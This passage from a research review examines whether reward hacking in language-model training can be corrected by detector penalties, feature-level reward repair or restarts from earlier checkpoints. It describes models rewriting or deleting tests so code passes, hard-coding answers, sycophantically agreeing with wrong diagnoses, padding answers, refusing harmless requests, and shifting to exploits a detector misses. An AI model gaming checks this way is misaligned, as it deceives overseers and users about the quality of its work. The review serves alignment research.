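A probe trained on this hack was much more successful. Wong and colleagues let three runs hack freely, trained a probe on the results and used it as the detector in new runs. The probe caught 92% of hacks in testing, and it suppressed hacking both when they repeated the original three runs and when they used seven new seeds. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because the training method was the same and only the detector had improved. However, training the probe required letting a model hack first and having a reliable way to label what it did.

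Making the penalty larger can compensate for a weak detector, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Wong and colleagues found that light or rarely triggered penalties did not hold back hacking at all, while heavier ones worked better. But when they set the penalty to as much as twice the reward for a correct answer and scaled it by the detector's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Using a better judge was safer. Models trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of the test problems afterwards, compared with 19.4% for models trained against the more capable GLM 5.1.

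Easier training problems also reduced hacking. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, so that the untrained model solved 49% instead of 20%, only 60% of runs without any detector hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little. A policy that already earns most of its reward by solving problems has less to gain from an exploit. A developer attempting a late correction could therefore start by giving the policy problems it can still solve.

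### Sycophancy in medical advice

In a second environment, Wong and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for answering patients' questions. Each question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for an answer consistent with a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Agreeing with the patient's mistake is *sycophancy*, and the model sometimes did this even before training.

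A simple penalty based on a probe did not reduce sycophancy, and one based on a judge reduced it only partly. Wong and colleagues then made the detectors more sensitive, used easier questions and switched to a stronger judge. With these changes, the penalty based on the judge cut the sycophancy rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, without lowering medical accuracy. The version with the probe cut it by 22.4 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but it dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them.

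In both results, sycophancy fell to the rate of a model trained without the faulty reward. The untrained model was already somewhat sycophantic, so this supports the claim that a detector can stop training from worsening a habit more strongly than the claim that it can remove one.

A third environment rewarded short biographies for detail as well as accuracy, and the model learned to fill them with invented facts. The improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86.2 points, almost to zero. However, the verifiable share of the model's claims rose only from 0.11 in unmonitored training to 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward did not favour detail. Wong and colleagues count a biography as a hack only if it is both very detailed and very inaccurate, so a model can stop hacking by this definition and still be less truthful than it would have been with a sound reward.

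How optimistic these findings seem depends on which detectors one considers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used the same model in similar coding and medical environments. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. After many more tests of realistic detectors, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

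### Correcting models that already hack

The experiments described so far start with a policy that rarely or only sometimes hacks. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that had already learned to hack by the end of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the proxy reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The hacks were milder than test rewriting. Some models padded their answers, because the reward model gave higher scores to longer ones, and others refused harmless requests, because it rewarded caution.

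Beigi and colleagues first estimate what the hacking model has learned to value. They train a scoring network to pick out the hacking model's response from a set in which the other four responses come from the original model. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to write each score as a sum of separate contributions:

R = Σ_i ω_i f_i + c

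Here f_i is the strength of feature i in a response, ω_i is how much that feature raises or lowers the score, and c is a constant. They use a small collection of known hacks to look for features that raise the score and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual on those examples. In the padded answers, these features included needless caveats and restatement. The contributions of the suspect features add up to R_hack, and the other features make up R_clean.

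They then fine-tune the hacking model in one of four ways:

- Method A rewards only R_clean, so hacking features no longer earn anything.
- Method B rewards R_clean − η · R_hack, where η sets how strongly to penalise the hacking features.
- Method C maximises R_clean while keeping the average of R_hack below a ceiling, usually 10–20% of its original value. The program raises the penalty automatically when the average exceeds the ceiling and relaxes it otherwise.
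- Method D uses no further reinforcement learning. It samples 16 responses to each prompt, picks the one with the best score under method B's formula, discards it if R_hack is still too high, and trains the model to imitate what remains.

Method B is the closest to an ordinary penalty, but it penalises features of a response by degree, whereas a detector would flag the whole response. The table compares the hacking models with the corrected ones. The gold reward comes from a scoring model that stands in for the true reward.

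| Model | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward | Responses both longer and worse than alternatives | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 24% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

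All four methods reduced the hacks and raised the gold reward. The comparison of methods A and B shows that penalising the hacking features worked better than ceasing to reward them. It also worked better than a plain penalty on length, which reached a gold reward of 3.85 and left a gap of 1.32 between the proxy and gold rewards. The corrected models refused harmful requests slightly more often than before. Beigi and colleagues state that these models kept their general abilities to within 3%, but the knowledge and mathematics scores they report are for models trained to reproduce the original behaviour, not for the corrected ones.

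The correction did come late, after the hacking habits had formed. Methods A to C succeeded even though their KL term uses the hacking model as the reference policy, which should hold the correction back. But the habits were only partial. The model that refused 23.4% of harmless requests answered the rest, so training had plenty of good responses to reinforce. Method D can only imitate good responses that the hacking model already produces. A padded answer also usually contains a usable shorter one, whereas a model that rewrites a test may have written code that does not work at all.

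Beigi and colleagues did not restore the faulty reward afterwards to see how quickly the hacks would come back. Their results show that a common habit can become much rarer without the responses getting worse, but not that it can be removed.

### Known hacks and settled habits

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers knew what a hack looked like. Khalifa and colleagues could compare each answer with the original puzzle. Wong and colleagues got their best coding results with perfect labels or a probe trained on the exploit they wanted to stop. Beigi and colleagues' method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, and they acknowledge that this limits its use when nobody has anticipated the behaviour. A developer with that much information about an exploit could often close the loophole instead.

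The first of two reasonable replies is that detection does not have to be perfect. The condition w(h − f) > 1 − s gives the accuracy needed, and a mediocre detector is enough if the policy is good at its task. If the policy solves 80% of its problems, a penalty equal to the full reward works whenever the detector's rate of flagging hacks exceeds its rate of flagging honest attempts by more than 20 percentage points. The policies in Wong and colleagues' coding runs solved far less than 80%. This reply assumes that the detector's errors stay random and that no other exploit earns more reward.

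The other reply is that a penalty, unlike closing a loophole, can discourage cheating in places where the developer has not looked. The HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset results are the best support for this, but they come from a single model that received the penalty early. The developer would also still need to know about one exploit to discourage the others.

A harder objection to answer is that most of these penalties began before the habit was dominant. Khalifa and colleagues' unpenalised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good model for testing a late correction, though they did not attempt one. It hacked on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, but on 85.0% when it sampled with ordinary randomness. At the second rate, only about 27% of groups of eight samples would consist entirely of hacks (0.85^8 ≈ 0.27), so most groups would include at least one answer without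 a hack for GRPO to compare with the rest. The habit is therefore less fixed than it appears from the 96.3% rate.

Whether the comparison would help depends on what the other 15% of responses are. The penalty from the original experiment could work if many are honest solutions, but if most are failures it would reinforce the hack, because a penalised hack still gets more reward than a failure. Setting p above 1 would make failing more rewarding than hacking, but the model would then have to relearn how to solve the puzzles, and it would need some honest successes to learn from. For a policy whose success rate has fallen to 10%, w(h − f) must also exceed 0.9. With the probe trained on general deception, h − f is about 0.41, so the penalty would have to be more than twice the full reward, which is beyond the range that Wong and colleagues tested.

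## The case that penalties replace one exploit with another

A penalty lowers the reward only for responses that the detector flags. If a policy can cheat in two ways and the detector flags only one, the other still earns the full reward, and training reinforces it as strongly as honest work. Some researchers therefore expect a penalty to change how a policy hacks more than how often it does so.

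A detector with a systematic blind spot is worse than one that makes random errors, because the policy can avoid the penalty entirely by switching to a hack the detector misses. A larger penalty does not help, because it never applies to that hack. The simulated detectors in Wong and colleagues' coding runs made random errors, so every hack carried some risk of a penalty.

To show that a penalty caused a model to switch from one exploit to another, an experimenter needs a comparison run without the penalty, because the second exploit might have spread anyway.

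### A detector that recognises one kind of hack

Ward and colleagues ran the most direct test, training Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which a model can edit its own test. After fine-tuning on examples that included a few hacks, the model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. On 2.0% of attempts it replaced the test with one that always passes, on 1.6% it deleted the rule that each number must appear exactly once, and on 0.8% it swapped in an easier puzzle. Other hacks made up the rest. The detector flagged every always-passing test and nothing else.

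Without a penalty, the policy learned to write always-passing tests on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped writing them altogether, but on about 26% of attempts it deleted the rule about using each number once. Given 4, 6 and 50 and a target of 104, for example, the policy can answer 50 + 50 + 4 once it has deleted this rule. Ward and colleagues got much the same result with several sizes of penalty.

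The penalty reduced hacking overall, from most attempts to about a quarter, but a developer with the same detector would have measured none. Ward and colleagues also ranked their trained models by a score that such a developer could compute, the proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks. Excluding the models trained with their own method, the top-ranked model was a penalised one that hacked on 28% of attempts.

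They then tested the models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, again with editable tests. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained each kind of hack.

| Problems | Model | Always-passing tests | Hard-coded answers | Other replacement tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Before reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | Trained without a penalty | 26.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
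| HumanEval | Trained with a penalty | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| LeetCode | Before reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| LeetCode | Trained without a penalty | 19.2 | 31.2 | 7.1 |
| LeetCode | Trained with a penalty | 0.4 | 28.8 | 9.6 |

The penalised exploit stayed rare even on problems unlike the arithmetic puzzles the model had trained on, but the penalty's effect did not extend to other exploits. On LeetCode, the penalised model hard-coded answers about three times as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and nearly as often as the model trained without a penalty. These averages come from three runs each, and the penalised runs varied widely (the standard error on their 28.8% average is about 10 points).

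### Filler words and other small tasks

Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earn another 0.1 points each. The detector flags the last three but not "indeed". With a penalty of 10 points for flagged responses, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

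This case is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Before training, the model's hack rate was 8.0%, of which 6.4 percentage points came from responses where "indeed" was the only rewarded filler. Training without a penalty also made "indeed" frequent, along with "actually". The penalty therefore narrowed the policy's choice of filler words without introducing a new one. The Qwen3-8B result is stronger evidence because the penalised and unpenalised policies favoured different exploits.

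The blind spots in the other tasks are just as simple. In one task, the model should sort a list of numbers but can also earn reward by copying the list unsorted. The detector catches exact copies but misses copies with commas between the numbers. Another task rewards the model for repeating a phrase more often than the user asked, and the detector misses the repetition if other words come in between.

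The researchers also tried filtering, which leaves flagged responses out of the update instead of penalising them. Averaged over the six tasks, policies trained with either method still hacked, almost always in ways the detector missed. Because filtering only stops reinforcing detected hacks, that alone seems to be enough to move a policy towards undetected ones.

Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when half of the training samples came from prompts on which hacking was impossible.

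None of these figures measures how common displacement is. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and detectors for which penalties would fail, in order to test GRAFT, their method for confining a hack to parameters that a developer can delete. They tuned the toy tasks until a penalty no longer suppressed the undetected hack, and they state that they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

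### A second exploit after a failed one

A policy can also change how it hacks without being penalised. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and code that also passed every test earned another 3. The models could rewrite the test function, although the prompt never suggested it.

At first, the rewritten tests contained real checks, which the models' own solutions usually failed. Phi-4-mini, for example, wrote a test that counted "abc" and "abdc" as more than one edit apart. They are one edit apart, so the model's function failed the test by giving the right answer, and the response earned only 0.5.

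Between about steps 10 and 25, both models mostly went back to honest solutions, probably because these occasionally succeeded. The failed rewrites alone cannot explain the change, because a failed honest solution that compiled also earned 0.5. If 5% of honest attempts succeed, they earn 0.65 on average (0.5 + 0.05 × 3), compared with 0.5 for rewrites that always fail.

From about step 25, the models went back to rewriting tests, now with functions that only printed a message such as "All tests passed", and earned the full 3.5 points every time. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in both models across five random seeds.

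Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they got too little reward for honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still went back. But easier problems could change a model's behaviour in other ways, so Wu and Tang also varied the amount of honest reward directly. They capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to the update at each step, trying caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Each step in their main experiments had 256 responses, so a cap of 10 would let training reinforce honest solutions in at most 4% of responses.

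The cap experiment is good evidence that hacking returns when reward for honest work is scarce. But the exploit still had value when that reward was plentiful. A test that always passes receives 3.5 points even on easy problems, which is more than the average for honest work unless the model solves every problem. Phi-4-mini may have kept solving problems honestly because its groups already contained many successes. In such a group, the reward for a hack is only slightly above average, so a rare exploit spreads slowly.

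This evidence bears on penalties only indirectly, because the first rewrites went unrewarded but were not penalised. A penalty could leave a policy in a similar position, with an exploit that no longer gets reward and too few honest successes to replace it. But a failed rewrite got the same reward as a failed honest attempt, whereas a developer can set a penalty so that the hack gets less. The experiment also does not show a policy escaping a detector, because the second exploit was a working version of the first, and a detector that flagged any change to the test function would have caught both.

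### Penalties that change during training

If policies keep finding new exploits, a developer could keep writing new penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks, replying to patients in counselling conversations and writing short stories. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the proxy reward.

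Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that the reward model favours and writes at most one new penalty, as a short description in words. Another language model then checks each new response against all the active penalties. The reward is

r = r_RM − 0.5 · n

where r_RM is the reward model's score and n is the number of active penalties that the response triggers. When a training step contains no response that triggers a given penalty, the program retires that penalty.

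Over 200 steps, the system wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, opening with "Okay, so" and offering the patient a menu of options. The story penalties covered flaws such as endings that run on long after the climax and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

Five of the counselling penalties that the system added after step 150 targeted less common habits, such as putting dashes between nearly every clause or assuring the patient that an exercise would be no burden. These habits disappeared within a few steps. The most common habits became much rarer but continued at low rates until the end of training. They included stacked questions, filler openings and telling patients what they had realised before they had agreed to it.

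The habits that seemed to disappear may have persisted at a low rate. Each step had 512 responses, and a habit that occurs in 0.1% of responses has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of them (0.999^512 ≈ 0.60). The program could therefore remove a penalty while the habit still existed. In the story task, the system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

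The common habits may have persisted because the reward model sometimes gave them more than 0.5 points. Any penalised response also declines slowly as it becomes rare, which would produce the same pattern. Baldo and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The penalties still greatly reduced the habits overall. At the end of a comparison run without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits. Replies averaged more than four habits each, compared with fewer than two under the penalised policy. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". In the penalised run, "Okay" openings spread at the same pace until a penalty targeted them, one of the few cases where a penalty curbed a habit that was already spreading.

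A count of known habits misses any exploits the system never detected, so the outside benchmarks matter more. On MindEval, which rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training, while the penalised policy peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. Two other judge models also rated the penalised policy higher, and it did better on a creative-writing benchmark. If the penalties had merely replaced these habits with equally harmful ones, the penalised policy should have declined as much as the other.

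The list of penalties shows signs of partial displacement. A penalty from step 25 targets scientific explanations that the patient did not ask for, and four later ones, from steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, target close variants. The policy may have moved from one variant to the next, or the system may have described a single habit five times despite a check meant to prevent duplicates.

Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model itself. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved on MindEval and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Most of the penalties the system wrote for this reward model differed from the earlier ones. One targeted replies as short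 as "Night.", the opposite of the padding that the first reward model had encouraged. The repaired reward model therefore had other weaknesses, but the experiment does not show one policy giving up a habit for another, because the new reward applied from the start of a separate training run.

### Whether the detector is at fault

Defenders of penalties can reply that a policy moves from a penalised exploit to an unpenalised one because the detector misses the second. On this view, the policy has unlearned the first exploit, and with a better detector, penalties would have discouraged both.

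Countdown-Code provides the best support for this reply. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised every kind of hack there, hard-coding on other programming problems also fell. It remained common on LeetCode after Ward and colleagues penalised only one kind of hack. The two experiments used different models and different versions of the programming problems, but the most obvious reason for the different outcomes is how many kinds of hack the detector covered. In discussing a harder version of the sorting task, Ward and colleagues accept that stronger monitoring and a sufficient penalty would fix the problem.

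Few tasks make it as easy to detect every exploit as Countdown-Code does. A detector that caught every bad counselling reply would have to reliably distinguish good replies from bad ones, and a developer who had one could use its output directly as the reward. For tasks like counselling, blaming the detector when a penalty replaces one exploit with another is correct but of little use to the developer.

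Penalties based on general-purpose detectors have reduced hacking but not eliminated it. Wu and Tang used Claude 4.5 Haiku as a judge and asked it only whether a response seemed to exploit the evaluation. Penalties based on its answers reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 99.9% to 31.6% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.9% to 23.6%. A penalty based instead on the models' internal activations reduced the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%. The paper does not break down the remaining hacks by type, so they could be new exploits or the old one at a lower rate.

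In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, many based on real regulations, and trained a language model to propose strategies that score well under them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, their program added a rule against it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned no reward. The model kept finding new loopholes during training, and stronger penalties slowed the search but did not stop it.

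The experiment's design partly explains this result. A valid strategy earned an extra half point if it beat the best score so far, so training directly rewarded the search for better strategies. The prompt also included the new rules, which specified exactly what to avoid. But updating the model's weights mattered too. In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the known loopholes, while a version given the growing list of rules without any weight updates found 43%. Liu and colleagues note that the added rules often closed only the shallow form of an exploit, which fits the view that detection is at fault. Their results also suggest that a developer may never finish repairing the detector if the rules leave enough gaps.

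Displacement may be less of a problem when a penalty is introduced late, because the model may rarely use other exploits by then. When Ward and colleagues introduced their penalty, the exploit that the detector missed was almost as common as the one it caught (1.6% and 2.0%), so training had plenty of examples of the missed exploit to reinforce. By contrast, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that Khalifa and colleagues trained without a penalty rewrote the test in more than 99.9% of its hacks under ordinary sampling, and changed the target or the numbers in at most about 0.1%.

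If a developer penalised only test rewriting in that model, it would produce very few of the other hacks for training to reinforce. Honest solutions would gain more probability than those hacks if they were even slightly more common at the start. If honest solutions were just as rare, the policy might mostly learn to fail, and it could still discover one of the other hacks later.

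## The case for restarting from an earlier checkpoint

When honest solutions have become very rare, a developer may repair the reward and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the habit formed, rather than correct the current policy. The new policy has never learned the hack, so the developer does not have to show that later training removed it.

Restarting discards all the training since the checkpoint, along with any honest skill the policy gained from it. The developer at least knows the size of that setback in advance, whereas the setback from a late penalty depends on how dominant the hack is.

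The checkpoint must also predate whatever made the hack easy to learn. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly hacked until reinforcement learning began, so a developer who went back to the last checkpoint with a low hack rate might choose a model like these and keep the source of the problem. Going back further can help because the developer can then filter the fine-tuning data, which worked better than any penalty in their experiment.

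Restarting with the same reward would probably produce the same hack, so the developer needs to fix the reward first. But the developer could also use the fixed reward to continue training the policy that hacks. The case for restarting depends on whether the fixed reward works less well on that policy than on an earlier checkpoint that hasn't learned to hack.

### Three ways to begin the next round

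*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested restarting from an earlier checkpoint with small language models. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect new preference judgements on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model on them and train the policy again. The new judgements should correct the reward model where the policy has been exploiting it, because they cover the kinds of responses the policy now gives.

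The policy was Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model first fine-tuned on example answers to instructions. The proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, both labeling the training data and providing a "gold" score in place of the true reward.

Each of the four rounds began with the current policy writing pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy on these choices. The proxy assigns a score R to each answer and predicts the choice with

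P(answer 0 preferred to answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁ − R₀))

They then trained a policy against this proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions.

A round could begin from the original supervised checkpoint, from the last round's final policy or from a mixture of weights. The mixture is

θ_k^init = (1 − η) · θ_{k−1}^init + η · θ_{k−1}

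where θ_k^init is the set of weights at the start of round k, θ_{k−1} is the set at the end of the previous round, and η is a number between 0 and 1. The new starting point keeps a fraction η of the change that the last round made. Setting η to 1 continues from the last policy, and setting it to 0 returns to the supervised checkpoint every time.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 200 nats. In later rounds, the results depended on the starting point.

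| Start of each round | Gold score in later rounds |
|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | Improved with each round, and by the fourth stayed positive even far from the checkpoint |
| Last policy | Collapsed again in the second round, with a mean no higher than zero in the third and fourth |
| Mixture of weights | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue the runs that had gone most wrong |

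Neither alternative matched restarting. Mixing did considerably better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or overtake restarting after more rounds. They also point out that restarting limits how far a policy can improve, since each round starts from the same checkpoint.

Even with restarts, a small amount of reward exploitation remained after four rounds, and the gains shrank after the third. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

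The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarting, because the continued and restarted policies trained on rewards from different models. Both sets of runs combined preference data in the same way, sampling equally from each round so far, but each policy wrote the answers used to train its next reward model. If a failing policy writes uniformly poor answers, choices between them may provide little information about what a good answer looks like. The continued policies may therefore have failed partly because their reward models were worse. A cleaner experiment would use a reward model from a restarted run to train a policy that had already collapsed.

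### Retained exploits or lost randomness

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies to falling entropy, meaning that long optimisation had made their responses less random. When a policy gives almost the same answer every time, training has little to compare, as in a GRPO group where every response earns the same reward. Earlier in the paper, they also mention the risk that the policy may be unable to unlearn undesirable behaviour from previous rounds. They did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

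The KL term probably did not cause the failure. It penalized each continued policy for moving away from its starting point, which was already exploiting the reward. But the coefficient was only 0.0001, so moving 200 nats away would lower the reward by 0.02 points.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the policy has only lost its randomness, a developer could keep it and restore some variety, for example by sampling at a higher temperature or rewarding entropy. If the policy has kept its exploits, these changes might only produce a wider range of them, which would make restarting more attractive.

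The results for mixed weights do not favour either explanation, because moving the weights back towards an earlier starting point could restore variety and weaken exploits at the same time. A better test would start with a policy that gives good but nearly identical answers and train it on the repaired reward. If that policy also failed to improve, lost variety would be enough to explain the result. Tracking particular habits, such as padding, from one round to the next would also help, because a policy that kept its old exploit could have the same gold score as one that found a new exploit.

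### Lasting effects of early training

Experiments outside language models give another reason to doubt that better training can fully make up for earlier bad training. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 passes through the data. They altered the data at first, gradually restored it over the first 1,000 passes, and used the complete, correct data for the remaining 1,500.

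| Training data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn after every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four classifiers ended up almost perfect on the training images, but those first trained on altered data made more mistakes on new images. A model trained out of a reward hack could likewise behave well under training conditions and worse elsewhere.

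Igl and colleagues think that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are good enough for the new data. They tested this by training networks on altered data for 700 passes and then on correct data for 800. To measure how useful the early features were, they froze those features after the first phase and trained only a new final layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy in this test did little harm to the network's final performance, while features that gave about 60% lowered it markedly. The network seems to replace useless features but keep mediocre ones. The result is also evidence against the idea that early training simply left the network less able to learn, because the networks with the least useful features recovered well.

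If hacks behave similarly, the hardest ones to unlearn may be those that share the most with honest work. Writing most of a working function and then editing the test might be harder to remove fully than an unrelated trick. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not reward an exploit.

Igl and colleagues' remedy is iterated relearning, in which a newly initialised "student" network periodically learns to copy the current policy's outputs and then replaces that policy. In the image experiment, students that learned only from a damaged classifier's predictions on the training images recovered the test accuracy of normal training. In reinforcement learning, the method improved performance on a navigation task and on unseen levels of several video games. Iterated relearning would not remove a hack by itself, because the student would copy the hack too, so a developer would have to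 correct the behaviour first.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports more severe effects in agents that store their experience in a "replay buffer" and train on it many times. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those steps before normal training resumed. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more steps. The paper calls this tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning the *primacy bias*.

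Another agent performed poorly because it made nine updates for every step it took. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

That result suggests that a practical way to restart is to discard the failed policy's weights and keep its records. Wong and colleagues did something similar with language models when they trained their most successful probe on runs in which the models had hacked freely. Those runs provided the information needed to repair the reward, and the new policies began without the habit.

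Nikishin and colleagues turned their finding into a training method. At regular intervals, they reset the last layers of the agent's networks, or all the layers in the simplest agents, and kept the replay buffer. The table shows average scores excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
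| SAC, simulated control from state measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control from images | 569 | 762 |

Emptying the buffer at each reset made performance much worse. Resets also did not help much on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently.

One of their examples resembles the case of a policy that still produces an occasional honest solution. An agent had to swing up and balance a pole, and was rewarded only for success. It reached the goal in about 2% of attempts but learned nothing from those successes, whereas agents with resets learned to do it almost perfectly. The failure came from the network that estimates future reward, which had converged to a useless solution. GRPO does not use such a network, so a language model trained with GRPO would not fail in this way.

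Another reason for caution is that these agents started from random weights and could relearn within a few thousand steps what a reset erased. A language model's weights hold everything it learned in pretraining, so returning to a checkpoint is more realistic than a full reset. A further reason is that the rewards in these experiments were correct throughout.

Later work with language models has had mixed results. Wolf and colleagues found that policies they kept training did worse than ones they restarted, as the primacy bias would predict, but lost randomness or poorer reward models could also explain this. Beigi and colleagues made existing habits much rarer without restarting. Their policies had hacked on only some attempts, though, so it is unclear whether a policy that hacks on nearly every attempt can recover as well.

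### Training new policies on a repaired reward

A restarted policy will look for exploits in the repaired reward just as the first policy did in the original. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested whether a repair holds up for a new policy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction:

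r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action taken and s′ is the next state. The correction g starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and refits g to all the preferences collected so far. The reference policy does not have to be very good.

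Preferences alone don't determine the correction, because a wrong ranking could mean that the reward is too high for the worse behaviour or too low for the better one. PBRR favours the first explanation. When the proxy ranks a pair correctly, an extra term in the training objective keeps g close to zero for both behaviours. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, another term keeps g close to zero only for the better behaviour, which encourages a lower reward for the worse one. The result is close to a learned penalty on the steps that the proxy overvalued. These extra terms fade over successive rounds, so the method can still correct a proxy that undervalues good behaviour.

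Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four simulated tasks in which the original proxy leads to hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards a high average speed, and self-driving cars learn to block a slip road so that other vehicles cannot join the motorway. In a small grid world, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead visit a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The researchers generated preferences from the true reward, with some randomness, rather than collecting them from people. On all four tasks, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone.

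They then discarded the trained policies and trained new ones on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. This tested whether the rewards would still work, since earlier research had found that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail when used to train another. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in the traffic task and in two others, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

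The researchers also trained the new policies for longer than the repair took. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse on the insulin task. They recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the repair took.

The insulin result shows why a restart may not be enough. PBRR corrects the reward using the behaviour of policies trained for a certain time, so a policy trained for longer may behave in ways the correction didn't cover. Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model for counselling had a similar weakness.

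These tests support the claim that a developer can repair a reward and then retrain from the beginning with it. The retraining test used only new policies, so it cannot show whether the hacking policies would have done worse on the same repaired rewards.

### What developers have done

Some developers already restart routinely. Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic's early project on iterated RLHF, published in 2022, restarted from the supervised model in every round. Public accounts are less clear about whether companies restart to deal with an unwanted habit, partly because withdrawing a model is a separate decision from how to train the next one.

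On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and returned users to an earlier version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other reward signals.

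The rollback changed which model people used, but it provides no evidence about whether further training could have corrected the faulty one. Restoring an existing version is a quick way to stop the harm while a company works on a correction. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was also refining its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

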